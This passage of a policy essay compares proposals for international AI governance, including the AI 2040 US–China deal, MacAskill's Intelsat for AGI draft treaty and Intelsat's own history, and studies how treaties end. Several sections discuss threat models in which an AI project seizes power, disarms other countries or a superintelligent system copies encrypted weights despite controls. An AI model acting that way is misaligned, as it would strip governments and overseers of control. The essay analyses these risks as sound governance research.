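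Alexander, giving his own opinion, says superintelligence arrives soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He thinks there is much less reason to hurry once aligned AI controls the most dangerous weapons, and that if the AI advised waiting until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should wait. The length of the preceding pause is also uncertain in his account. He describes a plan to spend about ten years using AI at the level of top human experts, but ten years from the mid-2030s would end around 2045.

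Neither Alexander nor the unofficial summary mentions an expiry date for the deal, a renewal vote or a right to withdraw. The summary describes the end of the deal as a breakdown that the two countries should prepare for. China would put its new data centres in Canada and America would put its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own chips there to keep the other from capturing them, which would leave both with less computing power for a race.

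The expected breakdown is also the authors' main reason for not waiting longer. Treaties can't last forever, they argue, and if this one failed, the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. Their example is the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which they say fell apart after thirty years. Alexander adds three other reasons to finish within a decade or two:

- A secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips might reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years.
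- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university-sized cluster train dangerous AI.
- A long delay would leave more time for other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that advanced AI might help to prevent.

The AI Futures Project starts from how long cooperation could last and tries to fit the preparations into that time, whereas ControlAI started from the time needed for preparations. If alignment turned out to need forty years, ControlAI's reasoning would support a longer ban, but the AI Futures Project would have to choose between relying on an unstable deal and going ahead too early.

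### Why several companies would keep building

*AI 2040* calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly towards superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *First look* at the scenario. It warns that a small group could use advanced AI to take power, and it proposes spreading development more widely. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

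An exclusive project could publish its algorithms too, but outsiders would have no comparable systems of their own. The AI Futures Project's proposal would avoid this by letting other companies catch up. This would not restart the race because the ceiling applies to all of them, so no company gains by skipping safety work to exceed it.

The ceiling also has to keep the countries roughly level. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown by a factor of (2.5/2)^10, or about nine, relative to China's, and China would have good reason to fear it. In the scenario, the two countries therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that everyone can inspect.

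Development would be spread out, but the United States and China would decide how far every company could go. Other countries would take part as something close to observers, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. This resembles exclusivity in that other countries would need the two leaders' consent to build anything more advanced, but the limit would also bind the leaders' own companies.

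### Is the timetable too fast?

The AI Futures Project takes seriously the objection that its deal would end too soon. It describes an alternative called Plan S, in which the world stops making AI more capable for at least several years and resumes once it has a safe way forward. One author commented under the project's announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

The choice, like the dispute over MIRI's halt, depends on how long cooperation would last and whether researchers could safely use more capable AI. The unofficial summary quotes the authors as saying that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

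Much depends on that forecast, and the precedents for it vary widely. If a deal signed in 2029 held for as long as the START treaties, it would last until about 2059, nearly twenty years after superintelligence arrives in the scenario. Alexander's other example, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, barely lasted two years by his count. A deal that short would fail under either plan, but a complete halt to training would leave the world further from superintelligence.

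The size of the data centres makes this problem worse. Plan A adds a lot of computing power so that AI can help with alignment research. If the deal collapsed and the chips survived, the race would resume at a faster pace than if there had been no deal. Larsen accepts this risk, but in a supplement described in the summary he argues that the expansion makes sense only if faster progress has large benefits, inspections are reliable, and each side would really destroy its chips. The last condition is the hardest to test in advance, since a government that expected war might decide to defend its data centres instead.

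One commenter on the announcement would instead restrict the supply of chips, which would slow improvements in algorithms. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave less computing power for a race if cooperation failed. But by 2040, a secret project with 100,000 chips might matter much more if everyone else had few.

Another commenter fears that researchers will discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The scenario's rules would make such a discovery public, so the commenter wants governments to stop researchers from sharing advanced results. An author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Others pointed out that the scenario already tries to slow improvements in algorithms. They also objected that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm,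 either could run it without the other noticing.

### Who would raise the ceiling?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the deal leaves the most important decisions unsettled, because the scenario explains in detail how governments would monitor computing power but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. Suppose that in 2034 American experts thought it safe to raise the ceiling and Chinese experts did not. China could prolong the pause indefinitely if both governments had to agree, but if either could act alone, the ceiling would last only as long as the more impatient government wanted.

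The same critic doubts that the threat to destroy chips would deter cheating as effectively as nuclear weapons deter an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree to tell them whether an AI project had become dangerous.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the two governments might never reach a deal. Washington would be reluctant to accept one that gave China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. The same conflict could return each time they discussed the ceiling, because raising it might help whichever country was better prepared to take advantage.

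## Intelsat, 1964 to 2001: how an exclusive international system lost its position

No government has tried any of the AI plans described so far, but Intelsat, the satellite consortium in Bostrom's comparison, did operate. For several years its members accepted that it should be the only international system of its kind. Its first terms were temporary and set a date for replacing them.

Intelsat relayed telephone calls and television between continents. It launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered the world by 1969. Each member owned a share of the satellites. COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 American law, held the American share and managed the system.

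### What the 1964 agreement made exclusive

Governments founded Intelsat on 20 August 1964 through the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966). Its preamble states the aim of a "single" global system, but no article forbids members from building another.

Intelsat's exclusivity came largely from unwritten promises. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz 1986), the United States regarded satellite communications as a natural monopoly and opposed separate systems, while European governments wanted the right to set up additional ones whenever their national interest required it. To break the deadlock, the negotiators mentioned a single system in the agreement's preamble, left the question of separate systems for later talks, and agreed orally that members would use only systems established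 under Intelsat.

The United States could also enforce this understanding, because it was the only member able to launch satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists a 1965 presidential directive, reissued in 1967, that prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. A member that wanted its own system would have needed a Soviet rocket or one it had built itself.

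Intelsat's exclusivity was weaker than the exclusivity in the MAGIC proposal. It bound only Intelsat's members, so the Soviet Union was free to build a rival system, and it covered commercial satellites but not military ones.

### American control of the votes

Each member's vote depended on its quota, which negotiators based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, but the annex in the UK Treaty Series lists 61.0%. The annex is probably right, since its quotas add up to exactly 100%.

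Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore not fall below 50.6% (61.0% × 0.83). Forethought gives almost the same minimum, 50.5%, although a starting share of 60.1% would have allowed the American share to fall to 49.9%.

With more than half the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote in Intelsat's governing committee. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some of these decisions, that threshold fell to 8.5% if the committee had not decided within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5% at the start, so if they sided with the United States, the European members could delay such a decision but not block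 it.

### Why the terms were temporary

The American government was losing the space race and wanted a quick success in communications satellites, where it was ahead. It also wanted to act before companies laid new transatlantic cables and before AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, built its own satellite system. Forethought argues that interim terms made a fast agreement possible by letting the negotiators postpone their disagreements.

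The United States cared most about the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. AT&T was working on satellites that would move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. The government wanted to reach developing countries, so it preferred geosynchronous satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth and work with simpler stations. Once Intelsat had built the system the United States wanted, American influence over later decisions would matter less.

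European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They expected their position to strengthen as the American lead shrank, so a promise to renegotiate was valuable to them.

American negotiators also expected their lead to shrink. They tried to make the interim period as long as possible and accepted that they would have to make promises about the permanent terms in return for early control.

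### The timetable for renegotiation

Article IX of the 1964 treaty set out three steps:

- Intelsat's committee had to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system becoming operational, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest.
- The United States had to convene an international conference within three months of receiving the report.
- The members had to aim to bring the new arrangements into force by 1 January 1970.

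The last date was a target, because Article XV kept the interim terms in effect until the new ones entered into force. The treaty set a deadline for renegotiating the interim arrangements but no limit on how long they could last, although Schwartz describes them as limited to five years.

The treaty didn't guarantee that the terms would change. In its report, the committee had to consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent. But the report also had to represent "all shades of opinion", which made it harder for the American majority to leave out European objections. Any new arrangements had to give all members a chance to help decide general policy.

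Other conditions favoured the United States. The new arrangements had to protect existing investments and stay consistent with the preamble's aims, including a single global system. The Europeans could therefore reopen the question of separate systems, but they had no guarantee that such systems would be allowed.

A member that disliked the interim terms could leave on three months' notice, after paying its debts and its share of existing contracts. Leaving would have ended its obligations to Intelsat, but the member would still have had no way to launch a satellite.

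### Four years of negotiation

The case for a single system had weakened by the time the talks began. According to Schwartz, planners had thought that worldwide coverage might take 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, with a large network of ground stations. Such a system would have needed global participation to fund and coordinate it. Early Bird showed in 1965 that geosynchronous satellites worked, and three of them could cover the world. A group of countries could now more realistically afford a system for its own region.

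The United States also weakened its argument by proposing separate satellites for its domestic communications, which gave Europeans more reason to ask for a regional system of their own.

The committee delivered its report in December 1968 and the first conference opened on 24 February 1969, both on time. The negotiations then took much longer than planned. The members were still discussing basic proposals at a second conference in February 1970, after the target date had passed. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise there, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft.

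The hardest question was whether members could build rival systems. The United States wanted them to promise not to establish, join or use any other satellites for international public services. France led a group of countries that opposed an Intelsat monopoly. They thought American companies were receiving too many of Intelsat's contracts, and they wanted more control over their own communications. The compromise let members set up regional systems after the other members had considered whether these would harm Intelsat economically.

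The final conference agreed the text in May 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years and six weeks after the target date. The interim terms had lasted eight and a half years.

The United States could have kept the interim terms in force for longer. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' text of the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new terms needed approval from two-thirds of the members, and those members had to hold at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the others could not replace the interim terms without it. It accepted the new agreement anyway. It had always expected to lose some influence, and a refusal might have led other members to leave.

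### What the new terms changed

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61.0% at first, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% on the board |
| Basis of voting shares | Quotas listed in the treaty | Each member's use of the satellites |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Role of all member states | No assembly of all members | An assembly with one vote per state |
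| Separate systems | Oral understanding against them | Permitted after consultation |

The 40% limit mattered less than another voting rule. The board could decide important questions by two-thirds of the votes, which the United States could prevent if it held 40%. But the board could also decide them if all but three governors agreed, regardless of voting shares, so the United States could no longer block a decision alone.

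Under the treaty, COMSAT's management contract would expire in February 1979, six years after the agreement took effect. Before then, the members had to study the alternatives, choose a permanent management structure and appoint a director general. The director general would take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract. COMSAT's term ended on schedule. The treaty set no similar date for the end of Intelsat's privileged position.

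### Approving rivals one at a time

Article XIV governed satellite systems separate from Intelsat's. A member that wanted satellites for domestic communications had to consult Intelsat's board about technical interference. A member that wanted them for international public services, such as telephone calls, also had to consult the assembly about whether the satellites would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The assembly had six months to respond.

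The procedure allowed members to object but not to forbid. The assembly could issue only recommendations, which Schwartz reports that both Intelsat and the United States regarded as not legally binding. Intelsat held that members had to consider them in good faith and explain any decision to disregard them.

In practice, the assembly didn't recommend against any of the proposals. Schwartz counted six separate international systems that had gone through the procedure by 1986, and Intelsat had found that none would cause significant harm. In 1979 the members cleared Palapa-B, which served Indonesia and its neighbours, and a European system proposed by 22 countries. In 1980 they cleared Arabsat, a system for the Arab states.

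The test depended on whether Intelsat would otherwise have carried the traffic. In the Arab case, the board thought the calls would have travelled over ground networks, so Intelsat would lose little. It reached a similar conclusion about Europe, where distances were short and ground networks already existed.

These findings were reasonable, but they made it easy for exclusivity to disappear gradually. Members considered each proposal separately, so several systems could pass the test even if their combined effect was large. A system could also grow after its approval. The European system went back for review in 1980 to add spare capacity and in 1982 to add digital services for businesses.

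By then, European governments no longer depended on American rockets. The European Space Agency developed its own launcher, Ariane, in 1979, and Europe launched the first satellite of its regional system in 1983.

The Soviet Union, which had never needed Intelsat's permission, launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought considers Intersputnik a minor threat because it remained small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. Domestic systems took some of its business in the 1970s, and regional systems took more in the 1980s.

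### The United States admits private competitors

The American government was originally the strongest supporter of a single system. In 1983 and 1984, five American companies applied to sell satellite links to Europe or Latin America in competition with Intelsat. On 28 November 1984, President Reagan decided that separate international systems were required in the national interest.

American law had allowed for this decision from the beginning. Schwartz points out that the 1962 law reserved the right to create additional systems if the national interest required them. The European governments had wanted a similar right in the 1964 treaty, but the United States opposed it.

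Reagan's policy initially limited the competition. The new companies could sell or lease satellite capacity for uses such as private business networks and television, but they could not connect it to the public telephone network. Intelsat would keep the telephone traffic on which much of its business depended. According to a regulatory text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, US officials admitted that no such restriction could be "air-tight", but they expected foreign telephone authorities to help enforce it.

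The US Federal Communications Commission conditionally approved satellite systems separate from Intelsat on 25 July 1985. The US government was still willing to consult Intelsat under Article XIV, but had indicated that it would not be bound by a negative finding if it believed it had acted in good faith. Intelsat could in theory expel a member that broke the agreement, but Schwartz thought it unlikely to expel the United States, since doing so would have severely damaged Intelsat.

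Several American agencies argued in a report that demand for advanced services had outgrown what Intelsat offered. Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same type of service, which helped countries with little traffic. Companies with heavy traffic wanted satellites designed for their own needs and had less to gain from sharing costs.

### Fibre-optic cables and privatisation

The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. During the 1990s, cables took over Intelsat's business of carrying telephone calls between fixed points, and Intelsat turned to other services and to regions without cables. The consultation rules in Article XIV did not protect Intelsat, because they covered satellites and their supporting equipment but not cables. Even a strict ban on rival satellites would not have stopped this competition, much as a compute threshold does not capture progress from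 better algorithms.

Competition also weakened political support for Intelsat. According to Forethought, Intelsat had to lower its prices in rich countries to keep customers there. It had to charge every country the same rates, so prices also fell in developing countries, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Rich countries saw less reason to maintain this arrangement, and after the Cold War ended, the United States was much less interested in using satellite communications to win over developing countries.

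In 1998, Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies Satellites, a new Dutch company that would compete with it. The members privatised the rest of the system in 2001. The treaty organisation, now called ITSO, no longer has a monopoly or owns the satellites, but it still oversees the private company's public-service commitments and has 149 member states (ITSO, 2026).

### How long did exclusivity last?

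The answer depends on what counts as its end:

| Event | Time since the 1964 agreement |
|---|---|
| The treaty procedure for separate systems takes effect, February 1973 | 8.5 years |
| Members clear the European regional system, 1979 | About 15 years |
| The United States decides to allow private competitors, November 1984 | 20 years |
| Members privatise Intelsat, 2001 | About 37 years |

The first date best marks the end of the exclusivity rule itself, because members then replaced an oral promise not to build rival systems with a procedure for approving them. Intelsat's strong market position lasted longer because rivals needed time to build satellites and find customers. Members loosened the rule by negotiation, and competition then eroded Intelsat's position. Neither change was caused by an expiry date.

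Although the members missed the 1970 deadline, it obliged the United States to open talks even though it was satisfied with the existing terms. The outcome of the talks depended instead on how much the other members' bargaining position had improved.

That improvement was possible because European countries remained free to develop satellites and rockets while Intelsat held its monopoly. A ban on advanced AI training would take away the equivalent freedom. Rival satellite systems could cost Intelsat money, but they did not threaten anyone's safety, so its members could accept them without first proving that they were safe.

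## Forethought's Intelsat for AGI: an interim treaty with a renegotiation deadline

Intelsat's founders put off their hardest disagreements by signing temporary terms and setting a date for permanent ones. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes doing the same for AGI in a January 2026 note for Forethought on the design of an international project. The note ends with a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. Unlike the plans for MAGIC and GUARD, the draft sets a date by which members must agree new terms.

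MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. He doesn't currently plan to continue the research. He made the proposal concrete so that people could judge whether such a project is feasible, and so that a design would exist if political opinion suddenly shifted. He says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the note, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

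He lists his aims in rough order of importance. Political feasibility is first and the short-term monopoly on developing AGI is second. Avoiding decisions that would be hard to reverse is last, and he qualifies it with "where possible". He would apparently choose the monopoly over reversibility if the two conflicted.

### What the members would give up

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy shares and join later. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not agree to that.

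The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would make AGI arrive sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of its competitors could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken.

Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, the same figure as Aguirre's cap, only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. This monopoly is narrower than MAGIC's. For example, a Japanese company might get permission to train a very large model of protein structures, but not a general-purpose model that could design its own successor.

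Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains this exception by arguing that an international project should restrict the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible. If models that are good at science and programming are always good at AI research too, the project would have to refuse nearly every request, and its monopoly would be almost complete.

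The treaty would not bind countries that stayed outside it. A non-member that exceeded the threshold without permission would lose its "good standing", and with it a share of the profits, access to the project's models and all AI-related trade. A country with enough chips of its own might accept those losses and build AGI anyway, which would end the project's monopoly regardless of the treaty's deadline.

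### Five years after AGI, or 2045

The preamble describes the draft treaty as the basis of an interim arrangement. Members must make definitive arrangements "not more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045", whichever is sooner. The table shows how this would work if the treaty took effect in 2028.

| AGI arrives | Deadline for new terms | Time from AGI to deadline | Length of interim terms |
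|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 5 years | 7 years |
| 2036 | 2041 | 5 years | 13 years |
| 2042 | 2045 | 3 years | 17 years |
| 2044 | 2045 | 1 year | 17 years |
| Not by 2045 | 2045 | None | 17 years |

The fixed date matters only if AGI arrives after 2040. It prevents the interim terms from running indefinitely if nobody builds AGI, but it also leaves less time to learn from AGI before the deadline if it arrives late. MacAskill doesn't explain why he chose five years or 2045.

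The date of AGI depends on a demanding definition. The system must do essentially all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. AI could take over most AI research in 2029 but remain worse or more expensive than plumbers and nurses until 2033. The five years would then end in 2038, nine years after AI research began to accelerate.

If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft doesn't specify who would appoint the committee. A government that liked the interim terms would have an interest in a late ruling, because each year of delay could extend those terms by a year, up to 2045.

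The draft also doesn't specify what happens to the ban on outside training if members miss the deadline. The 1964 Intelsat agreement, as printed in the UK Treaty Series, kept its interim terms in force until new ones replaced them, but MacAskill's draft has no such rule. "Interim" could mean that the whole treaty lapses and members regain the right to train large models. But the clause reads more naturally as a renegotiation deadline than as a sunset clause, because nothing in it lifts the ban.

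Exclusivity may continue even if members meet the deadline. The definitive terms could open AGI development to licensed companies in 2035 or make the project's monopoly permanent, and the draft doesn't require either outcome.

It also leaves out the provisions that made Intelsat's members negotiate, including a date for a report on the options and a government responsible for calling a conference. It has no withdrawal clause either, so a member unhappy with the talks would have no stated right to leave.

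### Who could change the terms

Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The treaty would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and offer the remaining 23% for sale in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with at least 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need two-thirds, so the United States could also block any amendment. If all the shares carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds required. They could then amend the treaty against the wishes of every other member, but only if nearly all the founders agreed.

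Companies and individuals could buy shares but could not vote. If the treaty counted only shares with votes, each sale to a company would increase the voting power of the governments. With n percentage points of equity held without votes, the American share would be:

52 / (100 − n)

If companies bought 22 of the 23 points for sale, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes (52/78), enough to amend the treaty alone. Unsold shares would have the same effect. Because the project would sell its shares in stages, the United States might start with 67.5% of the votes (52/77) and fall below two-thirds only after other countries had bought more than one point.

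It is less clear whether the reserved 10% would carry votes. MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members receive, which suggests that non-members' shares would have no votes. In that case, American control would be even stronger.

| Equity without votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| The reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Half of the 23% for sale | 58.8% | 75.7% |
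| All of the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| All of the 23% and the reserved 10% | 77.6% | 100% |

A treaty could avoid this by requiring amendments to have the support of two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. The United States would then always need other governments' support to pass an amendment. The draft refers only to two-thirds of "vote share".

In MacAskill's main text, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule. MacAskill probably meant to keep it, since he presents the appendix as a fuller version of the same proposal and says that the most important decisions should meaningfully constrain American power. As written, though, the appendix could let the United States rewrite the treaty by itself.

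The United States would have a veto with or without this rule. If its government preferred the interim terms in 2035, it could reject every alternative. The draft doesn't specify what majority would be needed to adopt the definitive arrangements, but the other members could not outvote the United States if the arrangements counted as an amendment.

The United States might not need an amendment to change how much the monopoly covers. The project can adjust the 10^27 FLOP threshold and approve outside training runs, and neither power is on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so both would need only a simple majority. An American government could raise the threshold to 10^29 FLOP so that its own companies could train larger models without approval, which would loosen exclusivity years before the deadline. It could also keep the threshold and approve requests from Californian companies while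 refusing those from German ones.

Enforcement, by contrast, is a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty for ignoring the threshold itself. Its partners could block penalties against themselves only with more than a third of the votes or, under the rule in the main text, the support of at least four founders.

Forethought intended much of this imbalance. Its series presents the plan as letting the United States run the project day to day while giving other countries real influence over a few decisions. This makes American participation more likely and reduces delay. But the ban's scope is one of the things other members would most want to influence, because it determines what their own companies may build.

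### Four years of talks

If negotiations over AGI took as long as Intelsat's, members would have to start them within a year after AGI arrived or by 2041, whichever came first. They would have until 2031 if AGI arrived in 2030, but if it arrived in 2042, they would need to have started a year earlier.

The AGI talks could go faster than Intelsat's, since the nine founders would be a smaller group and AI might help draft and compare proposals. But the stakes would be much higher. Intelsat's members mainly disagreed about contracts, votes and regional satellites, while these governments would be deciding who controls a technology that could replace most human labour.

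The world could also change so much during the talks that an offer that seemed generous when the conference opened would be out of date long before it ended. MacAskill describes a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the possibility of an economy that doubles every year. At that rate, the economy would be 16 times its original size after four years and 32 times after five.

Intelsat's deadline worked partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought's 2025 study of Intelsat acknowledges that the American lead in AGI may instead grow, which could make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control.

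The other founders could also lose bargaining power over time. The Netherlands can threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, according to the 2025 study. That dependence would fall if the United States developed its own industry or already owned enough chips to build AGI, so a threat that was powerful in 2028 might have little effect in 2035.

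MacAskill suggests that democratic countries could put pressure on the United States by starting a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that ended American dominance in airliners. The treaty would also take away this threat, because countries that joined the project would need its approval to train the models for such a programme, and the United States could block approval in a simple-majority vote.

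MacAskill also argues that the plan would appeal to the United States because it would entrench American dominance through a monopoly that the country largely controlled. That gives an American government a good reason to sign, but it is also a reason to expect that government to resist ending the monopoly when the deadline comes.

### Could the project outgrow the deadline?

A more serious worry is that the project might no longer need its members' consent. In Forethought's paper on world government, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that a project with superintelligence might, for example, quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed.

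If this took 18 months, a deadline five years after AGI would come three and a half years too late. The other governments could still hold a conference in year five, but they would be asking for power they could no longer take back. If progress were slower, or other developers stayed close behind, the project would have more reason to bargain.

Outside governments might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. According to the paper, such threats would probably work less well against a consortium, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Intelsat for AGI's founders would include several countries essential to that supply chain, though not Taiwan. The project's military power and share of the supply chain would help it keep its monopoly but also make it harder for outsiders to restrain, so its members would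 have to restrain one another.

A footnote to the forum version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), gives a deliberately simple model of how needing several leaders to cooperate might protect the project from an authoritarian takeover. It assumes that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting authoritarian control. If n leaders must cooperate to take over the project, the chance that all of them are willing is 0.2^n, which falls from 20% with one leader to 0.16% with four.

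The voting rules largely determine n. If the United States could amend the treaty alone, n would be one. If it needed five other founders, n would be six and the formula would give 0.006%. That understates the risk, because an American president could recruit any five of the eight other founders. Allowing for this raises the chance to about 0.2%, still a hundredth of the chance for a president acting alone.

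The result depends on treating the leaders as independent. But the same political movement could win elections in several of these countries, or one powerful ally could pressure the rest. A reader of the forum version raised a similar concern and recommended institutions that could survive several related failures at once. Another pointed out that nobody has tested democratic governments in a situation where elected leaders could seize so much power so quickly.

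MacAskill and Hadshar want the first terms to be temporary partly because of voting shares. They would fix each country's share so that no government can gain power by creating millions of digital citizens, but they accept that fixed shares could become badly disproportionate over time.

If members wait, they will know more and have AI to help them, but those outside the inner circle may have less power to insist on terms that reflect what they have learned. MacAskill's clause gives more weight to knowledge, although it sets only a latest date, so members could agree on permanent terms before anyone builds AGI.

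Another note in the Forethought series takes the opposite approach. Once AI passed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. The talks would begin while governments might still be able to affect the outcome. But Intelsat's members needed about 50 months, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work in practice.

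### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's main proposal for reducing the danger of an American takeover is to put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Every data centre would have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could access. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights, divide them among the founders and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

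One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, splits a secret such as an encryption key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it and any smaller number reveals nothing. If there were nine pieces and six were needed, the United States could unlock the weights only with the help of five other founders.

These safeguards could help enforce the deadline. If the American government took over the data centres in its territory in 2033, its partners could try to shut them down. If it refused to negotiate, they could withhold their pieces of the key the next time the project needed to decrypt a model.

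The kill switches would work better against an open seizure than against delay. By 2035, hospitals, armies and power grids in every member country might depend on the project's AI, so a government that used the kill switch would harm its own citizens as well as the Americans. That might be worth doing to prevent a dictatorship, but not to win a larger voting share. The note doesn't specify whether one government could use the switches alone.

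Dividing the weights also protects a model best while nobody is using it. The project's chips would need the decrypted weights to run the model, and an American agency that controlled the building might find a way to copy them. Secure chips could make copying harder, though a superintelligent system might make it easier. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether any technical measure could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

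MacAskill thinks the United States might not tolerate kill switches that foreign leaders could use on its data centres. As a more acceptable alternative, he suggests that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would weaken the other founders' threat, since the American chips would survive.

The draft treaty doesn't include the kill switches or the divided weights. Its appendix divides the data centres between the United States and the other founders but doesn't mention a way to shut them down. If governments signed the treaty as written, they would have no physical way to make the United States meet the deadline for agreeing new terms.

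Countries outside the founding group would have less protection in either version, because they would hold no piece of the weights and have no access to the switches. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of non-members in good standing, but those countries would depend on the founders to keep that promise after the deadline.

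## Fixed terms, conditions and withdrawal: how an end can be written into a treaty

MacAskill's draft treaty sets 2045 as the deadline for new terms but does not specify what happens if members miss it. In a 2026 paper, Finke asks what should have to happen before governments relax an international limit on AI. He thinks earlier authors gave this question little attention because they were working on the restrictions themselves.

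Finke's example is an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computation members may use to train a model. It exempts no developer, so there is no exclusive project. A few countries outside the agreement have weaker but real AI programmes. No member can switch off another's data centres, so members comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Finke chose these pessimistic assumptions to show that his agreement could survive them.

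He expects members to raise the cap in steps, each with its own condition. Raising it far enough would have the same effect as ending the agreement.

### How existing treaties end

Finke examined nine treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies a condition under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and its obligations end. Their final clauses mostly deal with members that want to withdraw. Drafters who wanted to lift an AI ban once researchers had shown that development was safe would therefore have little precedent to follow.

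| Treaty | Term | Leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months' notice | The members extended it by 5 years, Russia suspended its participation, and it has now expired |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | A minimum term, then until a member gives notice | 2 years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice |
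| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months' notice | Nobody has left, but Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None stated | 1 year's notice, after 3 years in force | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, with no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody has left |

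Famous treaties like these are not typical. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos took a random sample of 234 agreements signed between 1925 and 2004 from the United Nations' published collection. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that more than half of them have a limited term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) puts the share at over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. An earlier Koremenos study, cited in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, found that about half of security treaties have a limited term, which averages five years.

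Koremenos attributes this to uncertainty. Governments choose a limited term when they can't predict who will gain from an agreement or how it will work in practice. To test this, one team of coders recorded each agreement's clauses, while a separate team judged what problems the governments had faced. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty of this kind, and those were more likely to have an end date. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos also found that governments use end dates more when they are averse to risk.

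Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. Both sides could sign because the agreement had a limited term. They renegotiated the quotas three times, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. The cooperation lasted about 25 years through a series of temporary agreements.

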